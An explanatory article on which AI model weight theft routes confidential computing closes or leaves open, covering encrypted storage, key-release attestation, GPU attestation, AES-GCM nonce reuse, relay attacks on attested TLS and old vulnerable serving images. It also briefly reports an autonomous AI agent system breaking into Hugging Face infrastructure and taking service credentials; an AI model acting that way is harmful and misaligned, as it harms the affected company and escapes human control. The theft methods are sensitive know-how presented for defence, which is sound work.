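# Which model weight theft routes confidential computing closes and which it leaves open

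## When are model weights exposed, and what does confidential computing change?

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A company that sells access to a private model keeps the weights on servers, often rented ones, and lets customers send the model text and get text back. Confidential computing is a set of hardware features meant to keep the weights unreadable to everyone else with access to those servers, including the firm that owns the machines. The model runs in memory that the rest of the machine cannot read, and the owner of the weights releases the decryption key only after the hardware produces a signed statement of what software is running.

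Confidential computing is older than the current AI boom. AMD put a first version into its server processors in 2016, and Intel, IBM and Arm have since designed their own, according to a survey by Bertani, Caraccio and colleagues, in *Confidential Computing* (2025). NVIDIA, whose graphics processors (GPUs) do much of the arithmetic in AI, added support with the generation that includes its H100 chip. The technology appeals to AI companies because it could let them run a model on someone else's computers without the owner of those computers being able to keep a copy. Whether it prevents copying depends a good deal on how a thief tries to get the weights.

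### Why one copy is enough

Nearly all the expense of building a model goes into producing its weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a US research organisation's study of how to prevent their theft, makes this point. It cites an estimate of thousands of GPU-years of computation for OpenAI's GPT-4, and reported training costs of $78 million for that model and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids this expense and needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power for inference, the work of producing answers from a trained model. RAND put the cost of inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief may be able to work out the architecture, meaning the layout of the calculations, from the structure of the weights.

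The owner cannot recall a stolen copy. Monitoring, usage limits and account bans work only on the owner's service, so they don't affect a copy the thief runs elsewhere. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly.

A thief also doesn't need every bit of the weights. Models still perform decently when each weight is rounded to four bits, so a thief could shrink the file this way before taking it. Many large models also use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some parts of the network work on any given token, and RAND thought that even a quarter of such a model's weights might give a thief dangerous capabilities. RAND advised defenders to assume that the amount worth stealing is at most a tenth of the model's size in memory.

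### Storage, transfer and use

Model weights pass through all three states of data that security engineers distinguish: at rest on a disk, in transit across a network, and in use while a processor works on it. After training, the weights sit in a file in the owner's storage, usually with backups. The owner then sends the file to the machines that will serve customers, which load it into memory and keep it there for as long as the service runs.

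Ordinary encryption protects model weights in storage and in transit, since someone who copies the encrypted data without the key has nothing usable. A disk or cable only has to hold or carry the data, but a processor has to calculate with it. To answer a prompt, the processor multiplies the input by the model's weights, layer after layer, and the results are right only if it uses the true values. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the AI developer Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), therefore treats full decryption as a requirement. Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on encrypted data, but the white paper describes it as too immature for the scale and speed that AI inference demands.

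A serving machine holds readable weights in memory, and a commercial service may run around the clock. On an ordinary rented server, many people could reach that memory. Cloud companies use a program called a hypervisor to create and run virtual machines, which behave like separate computers, on a physical server (the host). The hypervisor controls the memory of every virtual machine on the host, so an administrator or intruder who controls the hypervisor can copy a customer's memory without touching the encrypted disk. Bertani and colleagues write that the customer in this setting has to trust both the hypervisor's supplier and the cloud company.

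### The parts of a confidential system

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is an area where software runs in isolation enforced by the processor. Even the core of the host's operating system cannot access its memory. Debugging features that would let an outsider pause a program or watch it run are disabled inside it. The hardware can also sign a statement of what the environment contains.

A TEE can be as small as one program, but AI models usually run in a confidential VM, where the TEE is an entire virtual machine. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The hypervisor still starts the machine, gives it processor time and can shut it down, but memory encryption and access checks stop it from reading what is inside. A confidential VM is more convenient than a smaller TEE, but it brings an operating system and its background services into the protected area, and Pattern Labs and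 Anthropic point out that each of these gives an attacker another target.

Most of the computation takes place on GPUs, which are separate devices, so the protection has to cover them too. In confidential mode, an NVIDIA GPU blocks the host's access to its memory and encrypts the data it exchanges with the confidential VM. To load the weights, software in the confidential VM decrypts them with the owner's key, encrypts them again for the GPU, and places them in a staging area called a "bounce buffer". The GPU then copies the encrypted weights from the buffer and decrypts them.

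Isolation alone is not enough, because a thief can rent a confidential VM too. The owner also has to know which software is requesting the weights. To identify it, the hardware computes measurements, which are cryptographic hashes that change if anyone alters the firmware or software they describe. The chip reports these measurements in a signed statement called an attestation. It signs with an attestation key, a private key that should never leave the chip, and the manufacturer's certificates let an outsider check that the signature came from genuine hardware. Attestation identifies software but does not assess its quality, so a program with a serious security flaw still produces a valid measurement.

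The key service holds the key to the encrypted weights file, along with a key-release policy that specifies which hardware and software may receive the key.

In outline, the owner builds a serving image, the package of software that will decrypt, load and run the model, and records the image's measurements. The owner then encrypts the weights and sends the key to the key service. The cloud company starts the image in a confidential VM with GPUs in confidential mode. The key service checks the attestation against its policy and, if it matches, sends the key into the VM. The image decrypts the weights and loads them onto the GPUs. Its inference server, the program that accepts requests, then begins answering customers. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* requires any component that can access readable weights to be inside the attested environment.

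With confidential computing, the owner of model weights still relies on the hardware manufacturer, on the key service to apply the right policy, and on the serving image not to leak what it decrypts. The key service and serving image don't come from the manufacturer, so Bertani and colleagues seem too generous when they write that the manufacturer is the only remaining point of trust.

### A one-terabyte example

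For example, suppose a company owns a private model with one trillion weights at one byte each, stored in a file of 1,000 gigabytes, or 1 terabyte (TB). The company rents two servers from a cloud provider, each with eight H100 GPUs. Eight H100s have a total of 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, by NVIDIA's specification, so the model does not fit on one server. It fits on two, with 280 gigabytes left over for the working data of customers' conversations. A simple split puts the first half of the model's layers on one server and the rest on the other, about 500 gigabytes each.

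These sizes are realistic. Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI whose weights are public, also has a trillion weights at one byte each. *Kimi K2 Instruct*, a set-up guide from the developers of the widely used inference server vLLM, gives sixteen GPUs as the smallest deployment on the H800, a close relative of the H100. A terabyte is not especially large by the standards of late 2026. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, has 2.78 trillion weights in a 1.56 TB file, according to AMD (2026).

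The table follows the example's weights from storage to GPU, first on ordinary rented servers and then with confidential computing.

| Where the weights are | Ordinary rented servers | With confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| Storage, backups and local drives | Encrypted, with the key in a conventional secret store | Encrypted, with the key reserved for attested software |
| Network link to the servers | Encrypted connection | Encrypted connection carrying an encrypted file |
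| Memory of the virtual machine | Readable to the hypervisor | Readable only inside the confidential VM |
| Connection between processor and GPU | Readable | Encrypted |
| GPU memory | Within reach of the host | Host access blocked |

A careful company encrypts its files and connections anyway, so in the first two rows confidential computing changes only who can get the key. It makes a bigger difference in the last three rows, where the host could previously read the weights.

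The table simplifies how confidential VMs use GPUs. In the software that NVIDIA (2025) released in August 2025, the H100's full confidential mode allowed only one GPU per confidential VM, a limit NVIDIA called temporary. One H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, far too little for each server's half of the one-terabyte model. To give all eight GPUs to one confidential VM, the operator had to use a different mode, Protected PCIe, which encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs but not between one GPU and another. The example therefore has two confidential VMs, one per server, with unencrypted links among the eight GPUs in each server.

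Each server also has room for stray copies of the weights. NVIDIA's eight-GPU H100 machine has 2 TB of ordinary memory and about 30 TB of local drive space for cached data, enough to hold the whole file many times over.

### What NVIDIA claims, and what RAND asked for

*Deploying Proprietary Models Securely with NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Self-Hosted Virtual Machines*, which NVIDIA last updated on 1 June 2026, describes a design for this kind of service. The design is for AI companies that want to place private models on machines their customers control. NVIDIA promises in the introduction that the model provider keeps exclusive control of the weights even on those machines.

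The chapter on threats is more careful. According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the design protects against:

- a host administrator reading the memory of the virtual machine
- an attacker pulling unencrypted weights off a disk
- theft of keys from the places where virtual machines normally store secrets
- standard debugging or administrative tools attached to the protected workload.

More broadly, nobody with privileged access to the host, hypervisor, storage, network or data centre should be able to see weights or keys "through normal platform control". The same chapter names what the design does not protect against:

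- a malicious image supplied by the model provider
- vulnerable inference code inside the confidential VM
- an application that logs customers' data
- a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release system
- side channels, which are leaks through indirect signs such as timing or patterns of memory access
- physical attack.

The platform operator can also simply switch the machine off. That denies the service to customers but gives nobody the weights.

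Some of these exclusions matter more for weight theft than others. Logging threatens customers' prompts, as does a malicious image from the model provider, who already has the weights. An image becomes a theft risk if someone else tampers with it before the provider approves it. Vulnerable inference code is also a theft risk, because it continuously handles the decrypted weights. Excluding physical attacks fits poorly with the purpose of the design, since customers can open servers kept in their own buildings. The industry does not uniformly exclude these attacks either. Bertani and colleagues report that the Confidential Computing Consortium, the field's trade body, counts basic physical attacks as within scope and excludes only sophisticated ones.

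The phrase "normal platform control" is also ambiguous. It clearly covers an administrator using the tools that come with the job, but less clearly one who has found a bug in the isolation itself. NVIDIA is describing what its design should do, not reporting test results, so each route on the list still needs to be checked against what attackers and researchers have managed in practice.

RAND counted 38 attack vectors, or methods that could help someone steal weights, in nine categories. They range from exploiting unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, equipment tampering and military takeover. Most have been used in real attacks. RAND included a method if it found evidence of a successful attack, if most of the experts who commented thought the method was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public.

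Counting how many of the 38 attack methods confidential computing blocks would be misleading, because attackers combine methods. A stolen password, for example, may matter only because it gives access to a machine where another attack is possible. Some methods also bypass the hardware's defences entirely. In model extraction and distillation, an attacker reconstructs or imitates a model from its answers, which are supposed to leave the TEE. An attacker could also steal a forgotten unencrypted copy from before the model went into service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic limit their design to the inference computation and warn that insecure backups may defeat it.

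The experts RAND interviewed agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was a strategic next step for protecting weights. RAND placed it in the fourth of its five security levels, the one meant to stop most standard operations by the world's leading state-sponsored hacking groups. It attached three conditions:

- The TEE includes protection against physical attacks, which RAND noted that GPU implementations of the time lacked.
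- The key that encrypts the weights originates inside the TEE and is stored only there.
- The TEE runs only code that somebody has specified in advance, audited and signed, and that code outputs nothing but the model's responses.

In mid-2024 RAND also called the technology "nascent and not production-ready", but that description is now out of date. In its August 2025 release, NVIDIA offered confidential mode on its newer B200 GPU as a generally available product, and it now describes the feature as in its third hardware generation. In NVIDIA's benchmarks, inference in confidential mode ran at up to 98 per cent of its normal speed.

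RAND's conditions have held up better, and NVIDIA's design doesn't fully meet them. The design explicitly leaves physical attack out of scope. It also keeps the key in a key-management system outside the confidential VM, as NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes. It comes closer to meeting the condition on code, because the image is signed and measured. But NVIDIA says only that high-assurance deployments "may still call for" source review and outside audit, which RAND would require.

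RAND's rule about keys is the hardest to follow and perhaps the most debatable. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read it as requiring the key service to run inside the TEE, and they note that this is difficult on some current systems because they give a TEE no lasting storage for a key. The terabyte example adds another difficulty because two confidential VMs need the same weights, so either one TEE must pass a key to the other or each VM needs a separately encrypted copy. RAND wrote the rule with intelligence agencies in mind, so a company that mainly fears a criminal gang might reasonably settle for a well-guarded key service outside the TEE.

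### Closed, moved or open

A simple yes or no does not describe what confidential computing does to a given theft. Three verdicts are more useful.

A route is **closed** if it no longer yields readable weights, **moved** if the thief must now attack a different component to get them, and **open** if confidential computing does not affect it.

Whether encrypting the weight file closes a theft route depends on where the thief starts. Someone who buys a discarded drive holding the example's encrypted file gets a terabyte of scrambled data and no connection to the owner's systems, so that route is closed. An intruder who copies the same file from inside the owner's cloud account can't read it either, but may be able to reach the key service and try there next, so the route has moved to the key service. A thief who takes over the inference server with a malicious request controls a program that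 already holds the decrypted weights, so the file's encryption makes no difference.

Whether "the host cannot read the weights" is true also depends on the attacker's starting position. The claim may hold against an intruder who has broken into the hypervisor remotely but fail against a technician in the data centre who can open the server and fit a device between the processor and its memory.

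## Are stolen disks and backups still useful to a thief?

Copying a file from storage is the simplest way to steal model weights, because the thief needs neither a flaw in the processor nor access to a running server. The file could be on a drive pulled from a rack, in cloud storage, in a snapshot of a virtual disk, or on a backup tape. Encryption makes all of these copies useless to a thief as long as the key stays secret. But a company usually has other copies of its weights, and it may never have encrypted some of them.

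### Two keys for one file

Confidential systems commonly use envelope encryption, in which a data key encrypts the weights and a key-encryption key encrypts, or "wraps", the data key. The key-encryption key stays in the key service. The owner can store the wrapped data key next to the encrypted weights, since nobody can read either without the key service.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how the serving image gets the data key back:

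1. The image copies the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key into the TEE.
2. It generates a temporary pair of keys, and the signed attestation includes the public one.
3. It sends the attestation and the wrapped data key to the key service.
4. The key service checks the attestation, unwraps the data key and encrypts it with the temporary public key.
5. The image decrypts the reply with the temporary private key and uses the data key to decrypt the weights.

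Using two keys saves a lot of work. The key service only has to process the data key, typically 32 bytes, rather than a terabyte of weights. To replace the key-encryption key, the owner rewraps the data key and leaves the weights file alone. Each version of a model can also have its own data key with almost no extra work.

A thief who copies the whole storage bucket gets the encrypted weights, the wrapped data key and perhaps the serving image. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say the image must not contain any of the model owner's secrets, because anyone could extract them by reverse engineering, so it should not help the thief. The size of the weights file reveals roughly how large the model is. To learn more, the thief would have to guess a 256-bit key, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, or get the key from the key service.

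### What ordinary disk encryption already does

Ordinary disk encryption already provides some of this protection. It encrypts data on its way to the drive and decrypts it for any program with permission to read the file. This protects a drive taken from the building, but not a file that an intruder opens through a legitimate account. Encrypted cloud storage usually works the same way. Backups are often exposed because the backup program reads the files after the disk has decrypted them, so the tape holds readable weights unless the program encrypts them again.

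Encrypting the weights file itself protects the copies on stolen disks and backups, because they are then encrypted too. An owner can do this without confidential computing, by keeping the key in an ordinary key service that releases it to anyone with the right login. But the serving machine needs a login that can fetch both the file and the key, and an intruder who steals that login may be able to use it from another computer. If the key service also requires an attestation, the stolen login is not enough, because the intruder's computer can't show that it is running the approved image.

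| What the thief has | Disk or bucket encryption only | Encrypted file, key released to a login | Encrypted file, key released to attested software |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drive pulled from a server | Unreadable | Unreadable | Unreadable |
| A backup tape | Often readable | Unreadable | Unreadable |
| A login that can only read storage | Readable | Unreadable | Unreadable |
| The serving machine's login | Readable | Readable | Unreadable |
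| A login that can change the key-release policy | Readable | Readable | Readable |

A thief who steals the encrypted file can't read the weights as long as the key is safe. Plain file encryption already handles the first three rows, so confidential computing adds protection only in the fourth. In the last row, the thief has to go through the key service instead.

### Encrypting a terabyte

Very large files are easy to encrypt badly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic include AES-GCM among the algorithms that confidential inference systems use. AES is a standard cipher that scrambles 16 bytes at a time, and GCM is a method of applying it to longer data. Each encryption call needs a key and a nonce, a number that should never be used twice with the same key. GCM joins the nonce to a counter and scrambles the result with AES. It then combines the output with the first 16 bytes of the weights using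 exclusive-or (XOR), which flips each bit of the weights where the output has a 1. The counter goes up by one for each subsequent 16 bytes. GCM also produces a tag, a kind of checksum that reveals later tampering.

The counter has only 32 bits, so it eventually runs out. Dworkin (2007), in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, the official specification of GCM from the US standards agency NIST, set the limit for one call at 2³⁹ − 256 bits. In bytes, that is:

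(2³² − 2) × 16 = 68,719,476,704 bytes, or about 68.7 GB

Dividing 1,000 GB by 68.7 GB gives 14.6, so the owner of the one-terabyte model has to encrypt it in at least 15 pieces, each with its own nonce.

If two pieces share a key and a nonce, GCM combines both with the same stream of AES output. A thief who has the two encrypted pieces can XOR them together, and the stream cancels out. With P for the original weights, S for the stream and C for the encrypted result:

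C₁ ⊕ C₂ = (P₁ ⊕ S) ⊕ (P₂ ⊕ S) = P₁ ⊕ P₂

A thief who steals two sets of weights encrypted with the same key and nonces can compute the XOR of the weights without the key. Anyone who has that XOR and knows one set can calculate the other. Suppose a company fine-tunes a public model (trains it further for a particular purpose), then encrypts the original and its private version with the same key and nonces. A thief who steals both files could download the public original and use it to recover the private version.

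According to Dworkin, repeated nonces will probably also let an attacker work out the secret value used to compute the authentication tags and pass off altered data as genuine. This threatens the model's integrity more than its secrecy.

Overusing a key makes it more likely that a nonce will repeat by accident. For software that picks nonces at random, Dworkin allows at most 2³² calls per key, or about 4.3 billion. An owner who encrypts 15 large pieces at a time will never get close. But some software encrypts much smaller pieces so that it can read part of a file without decrypting the rest. With 4,096-byte pieces, encrypting one terabyte takes 244 million calls, so one key can encrypt it only 17 times. A company that encrypted twenty fine-tuned versions of the model with one key would exceed the limit.

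Exceeding the limit slightly would add little risk. Even after 2³² calls, the chance that any two random 96-bit nonces match is only about one in 8.6 billion. A programming mistake is a more plausible cause of repeats, such as a nonce counter that restarts from zero after a power cut. Dworkin requires designers to prevent such resets.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that key overuse may be more likely with model weights than with most other data because weights are so large. Using a new data key for each version avoids most of the problem. Where software can't guarantee unique nonces, the IRTF, a research body for internet technology, suggests AES-GCM-SIV, a variant of AES-GCM that leaks very little if a nonce repeats. It decrypts within 5 per cent of AES-GCM's speed but encrypts at only about two-thirds of that speed. This seems to suit weights, which the owner encrypts once and the servers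 decrypt many times.

A replacement for GCM is still some way off, as NIST had not yet drafted a revised standard in June 2026. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025) mentions workshop participants' complaints about the 2³² limit, which can force busy systems to change keys often. Its *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposes a wider version of GCM that would allow 2⁶⁴ calls per key and more data per call.

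### Copies that were never encrypted

Even perfect encryption of the finished file has no effect on other copies of the weights. A typical AI company might have several kinds:

- **Training checkpoints.** The training program regularly saves the weights so that it can resume after a failure. The last few checkpoints may be nearly as good as the finished model.
- **Finished weights awaiting encryption.** If training ends outside a TEE, the weights exist in readable form until someone encrypts them.
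- **Fine-tuned and compressed versions.** Each is a usable model in its own right. Rounded to four bits per weight, the one-terabyte model shrinks to 500 GB.
- **Research copies.** Staff need the model to test it, study its internals or train it further.
- **Old backups.** These may date from before the company introduced encryption, and nobody may remember that they exist.
- **Crash dumps and swap files.** An operating system may write the contents of memory to disk when a program crashes or when memory runs short.

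Crash dumps and swap files are the easiest to overlook, because the serving system itself can create them. The operating system inside a confidential VM reads the VM's memory unencrypted. If it writes a crash dump to an ordinary virtual disk, anyone who can read the disk can read the dump. The same applies if the serving image saves a decrypted copy of the weights on a local drive to speed up the next restart. In the two-server example, one such file could contain half the model.

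The owner can prevent this by turning off dumps and swap in the serving image, or by encrypting the local drive with a key that exists only inside the VM. If the attestation measurements cover these settings, the key service can refuse an image in which someone has changed them. Attestation does not help if the owner approved an image with unsafe settings.

RAND points out that most uses of a model do not require unrestricted access to its full weights, so staff could often run the model through an interface instead of keeping research copies. Some research does need the weights themselves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say confidential computing is also relevant to fine-tuning and interpretability research (the study of how a model works internally). But an owner who wants to protect this work has to build and approve further images for it, or leave readable copies with the researchers.

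Pattern Labs and Anthropic offer two remedies for the readable copies that training leaves behind. The first is to harden the servers that train and encrypt the model, then destroy the unencrypted weights as soon as the encrypted version is ready. They call this approach "best-effort", which is fair because the company has to find every copy, including those in snapshots and on tapes that it normally keeps for years. Once the unencrypted weights are gone, a company that loses its key also loses the model, so it will want a backup of the key, which a thief could steal too.

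The other remedy is to train and finish the model inside a TEE and encrypt it there, so that no readable copy ever exists outside. Even the model's owner might then have no direct access to the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest this approach could suit models that need RAND's top two security levels, but they leave its design to others. It would be a much bigger project than protecting inference, because training a leading model can involve thousands of GPUs, and every later step, from fine-tuning to compression, would also have to happen in a TEE.

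Until a company does one or the other, the storage route stays open for every unencrypted copy. A thief who finds an old unencrypted checkpoint in a forgotten bucket can use it without a key from the key service.

### What past leaks involved

Few leaks of model weights are publicly known, and most involved people who had permission to hold a copy. RAND counted one or two leaks, involving Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral.

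Meta released LLaMA in early 2023 to researchers who applied for access, and within weeks the weights were circulating publicly. According to The Verge's *Meta AI language model LLaMA leak online misuse*, one researcher compared the leaked files with the official ones and found that they matched. Meta would not discuss where the leak came from. If the source was an approved researcher, encrypting Meta's own storage would have made no difference, because the researcher would have had readable files. Meta could in principle have sent out encrypted copies that ran only in a TEE, but many researchers wanted to examine and modify the weights, which encrypted copies would have prevented.

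The Mistral leak is a better argument for confidential computing. In January 2024 a model called Miqu appeared on the forum 4chan. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access for leaking a compressed, watermarked version. A watermark can at most help trace a copy to its source. If Mistral had supplied an encrypted model that ran only in an attested image, the customer could have used it without holding a readable file, and an ordinary employee would probably have had nothing usable to leak. NVIDIA's design for private models on customers' machines is meant for this situation, although the hardware was very new at the time.

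A more recent break-in shows why the table's fourth row matters. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent system had got into part of its production infrastructure. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached some internal datasets and several service credentials. The company did not identify any theft of private weights in that first account. However, an intruder with the right service credentials can get past ordinary storage encryption. Those credentials would not have been enough to read a model that its owner had encrypted before uploading, with the key reserved for attested software.

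These cases are a poor guide to how often weights are stolen. The LLaMA and Miqu leaks became known because someone posted the weights online, whereas a spy agency that copied a checkpoint would keep quiet about it.

### Keeping the encrypted file for later

A thief who can't read the encrypted weights today may keep them, hoping to read them later. Security engineers call this "harvest now, decrypt later". Pattern Labs and Anthropic list several events that could make the stolen weights readable: a future break-in at the key service, a mathematical breakthrough against the cipher, much greater computing power, or a working large-scale quantum computer.

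Quantum computers are probably not the main worry for the file itself. The best known general quantum attack on a 256-bit AES key would take around 2¹²⁸ steps, which is far out of reach. The public-key encryption that protects the data key on its way to the TEE could be much weaker, because a large quantum computer would break the most widely used types. A thief would need to have stolen the file and recorded the key exchange, and would also have to break the encrypted connection that carried the exchange. Owners can guard against this by using newer public-key methods designed to resist quantum attack.

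A later break-in at the key service seems more likely, since it requires no scientific advance. The thief could wait years for a careless administrator or a software flaw. It is uncertain how much the weights would be worth by then, because newer models quickly overtake older ones, but an old model can still be valuable. Mensch described Miqu as an old model, yet The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that it matched or beat Mistral's strongest open model in most early tests. In one benchmark, only GPT-4 did better. A model with dangerous capabilities could also remain dangerous long after it stopped being commercially competitive.

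Changing the keys after a theft does not protect the stolen copy. The thief still has the old file and the old wrapped data key, which the old key-encryption key can open. The owner's best defence is to destroy the old key-encryption key, including every backup of it, before the thief gets it.

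## Can a thief get the key service to release the key?

A thief who has copied the encrypted weights may not need to break into the key service and steal its keys. Getting the service to unwrap the data key once is enough, because that key will always decrypt the stolen copy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that with a key service, reading the weights requires authorisation under the service's policy rather than knowledge of the key. A thief can therefore get the data key by stealing or misusing an authorisation.

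A thief should find it difficult to fool the key service's checks if the service performs all of them. Running an old approved image with a known flaw is easier, and changing the policy with a stolen administrator account may be easiest.

### What the service checks

The serving image begins by asking the key service for a challenge, a random number that the service will accept only once. The image also generates its temporary key pair, then asks the processor for a report that covers both. Reports on Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP have a 64-byte field that the image can fill as it likes. It can use a hash:

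report data = H(challenge ‖ temporary public key)

H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The hardware and its firmware fill in the rest of the report, including the measurements, and the image can't change those parts.

*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how Intel's version becomes a signed attestation. The processor adds a message authentication code, a tag that depends on a secret inside the processor. The hypervisor then carries the report to the quoting enclave, a small TEE that checks the tag and signs the contents. A malicious hypervisor can refuse to deliver the report, but if it changes the report, the tag no longer matches.

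The key service then has a list of things to check, and each one stops a different trick.

| Check | What a thief could do without it |
|---|---|
| The certificates lead back to the manufacturer | Invent a report and sign it with any key |
| The manufacturer has not revoked the certificates | Use a chip that the manufacturer knows is compromised |
| The challenge is fresh | Replay an old report from a genuine server |
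| The measurements match approved values | Run a program that decrypts the weights and saves them |
| Debugging is off | Run the approved image and read its memory with debugging tools |
| The firmware is recent enough | Run the approved image on a machine with a known flaw |
| The GPU evidence is valid | Get the image to load the weights onto an unprotected GPU |
| The reply uses the public key in the report | Pass on another machine's report and read the reply |

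Some of these checks overlap. A replayed report contains an old temporary public key, so the thief can read the reply only with the matching private key. The thief could have that private key after breaking into the server once it had made the report. Requiring a fresh challenge makes the old report useless even then.

The key service needs to check the debug setting as well as the measurements, because a confidential VM can have the same measurements whether debugging is on or off. The attestation report records the setting separately. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if a debug-mode TEE can decrypt the weights, they can probably be decrypted outside the TEE too.

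Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that if the key service validates signatures incorrectly, a thief could swap in a malicious image and still pass its checks. Even if the checks are correct, a thief who extracts a chip's attestation key can forge reports that pass them, although the best-known extraction methods require physical access.

### How the GPUs prove their identity

The weights end up on the GPUs, so the key service needs a report on the GPUs as well as on the confidential VM. NVIDIA has published only part of how its GPUs attest. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the process on an H100 from patents, open-source driver code and messages intercepted between the software and the GPU.

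During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique Device Identity Key into fuses on the chip and issues a certificate for it. When the GPU starts, it derives an attestation key from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware, so different firmware produces a different key. The Device Identity Key signs a certificate for the attestation key, and the attestation key signs the GPU's reports.

A chain of five certificates runs from NVIDIA's root certificate, through those for the GPU model, the provisioning authority and the individual device, to the one for the attestation key. In the set-up that Gu and colleagues studied, the program that checks the chain runs inside the confidential VM. It uses its own copy of the root certificate because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also queries an online NVIDIA service to check whether any certificate in the chain is no longer valid.

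Next, the program requests the attestation report, which contains 64 measurement records. Each record includes a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. NVIDIA publishes signed files of the expected values for each version of the driver and of the GPU's start-up firmware. The program downloads the right files, checks their signatures and compares the values. If any value doesn't match, the GPU fails the check. In the one-terabyte example, each server has eight GPUs, so there are 512 records to compare per server and 1,024 in total.

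The owner also needs to know that the GPUs in the reports are the ones attached to the VM. If the key service checks the VM's and GPU's evidence separately, a thief might pair a report from the confidential VM with one from an unrelated GPU. Intel describes attesting the processor and GPU together as more secure than attesting the GPU alone. Chantasantitam and colleagues put the GPU's evidence into the confidential VM's report data, so that one signature covers both. Their threat model excludes an attacker who physically swaps GPUs.

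The owner can instead leave the GPU check to the serving image. The measurements identify the image's code, so an owner who has reviewed that code knows the image will refuse an unverified GPU. This keeps the key service simpler, but the security of the weights then depends on one more piece of code in the image.

A key-release policy has to check the results of the GPU check as well as the signature, because a verifier can validly sign a statement that a check failed. A service that checked only the signature would accept a GPU that had failed. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists separate results for whether the challenge matched and whether the measurements matched, along with the driver and firmware versions.

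Genuine GPUs can also fail attestation. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* lists a known issue in which GPU attestation may report a mismatch in the record at index 9. The workaround involves fully stopping the machine. An operator under pressure to restore a service might instead drop that record from the policy, and a thief could then tamper with whatever it measures.

### Passing on another machine's report

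In a relay attack, the thief's computer requests the key from the key service, passes the service's challenge to a genuine serving machine and sends back that machine's report. The report is fresh and its signatures are valid, but it contains the genuine machine's temporary public key, so only that machine can decrypt the reply.

A system can lose this protection if it sends the key over a connection that is too loosely tied to the report. Researchers found this weakness in several forms of attested TLS, which adds attestation to TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web connections. According to Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs*, Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and two co-authors presented the problem to an internet standards group in January 2026. They used ProVerif, which searches a mathematical model of a protocol for possible attacks, and found that relay attacks worked on all current implementations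 that attest during TLS's opening handshake. These included Cocos AI's own product, Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's Private Processing.

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) describes a related attack that diverts a connection to a different server. In the two protocols the paper examines, the server sends attestation evidence in place of its usual certificate. The other side can check what software the server runs but loses the normal assurance of whose server it is.

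The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-33697. Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* argues that the researchers broke a way of constructing the protocol and that the hardware and attestation are unaffected, although some headlines suggested that confidential computing itself was broken. Anjuna sells confidential computing software, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the distinction matters for weights. A key service might give the data key to a thief if it sends the key through attested TLS without also encrypting it to the public key in the report. With that encryption, the key's secrecy does not depend on the connection.

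The thief may first need compromised credentials. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) cites earlier research in which such credentials made relay or substitution attacks possible against some designs. Encrypting the data key would not help if the thief had already extracted the temporary private key from the genuine machine. There is no standard fix yet, but a September 2026 draft submitted to the IETF, the internet's main standards body, compares candidate ways of binding the attestation evidence to the connection.

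A thief could also use their own server instead of another machine's report. A simple policy requires the approved image and a type of hardware, but anyone can buy the hardware, and the image is not secret. If the thief can get a copy of the image and reach the key service, every check in the table passes. The key and the weights are still inside a TEE, but it is in the thief's own building, where physical attacks are much easier.

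*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that the key service also check who manages the machine. Processors that support confidential computing have unique chip identifiers, which appear in the attestation or its certificates. The organisation running the servers signs its own certificate for each identifier, and the key service checks that the identifier in this certificate matches the one supplied with the attestation. An attestation from the thief's server would fail this check because the organisation has not signed a certificate for its processor. The organisation can revoke a certificate as soon as it sells a server or suspects a compromise, without waiting for the manufacturer. In Sakurai's tests on Intel hardware, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds.

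Intel has a similar scheme called Platform Ownership Endorsements. AMD lets registered cloud companies use a signing key that identifies them as the provider.

These schemes help less when the organisation that runs the servers is the potential thief. In NVIDIA's design for running private models on customers' machines, the customer's servers would be on the approved list. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own machines.

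### Old images that still qualify

A thief may be able to get the key without deceiving anyone about the software. Suppose the owner of the one-terabyte model approves version 1 of its serving image. Later the owner learns that a malformed request can take over version 1's inference server, and moves both servers to version 2. If version 1 is still on the approved list, a thief can:

1. find a copy of version 1 in a backup or an image store
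2. start it in a genuine confidential VM, with debugging off
3. let it request and receive the key
4. send it the malformed request and copy the key out of its memory.

Every statement in the attestation is true. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack and say the results could be devastating. Updating the production servers doesn't prevent it, because the thief doesn't use them. The owner has to remove version 1's measurements from the key-release policy.

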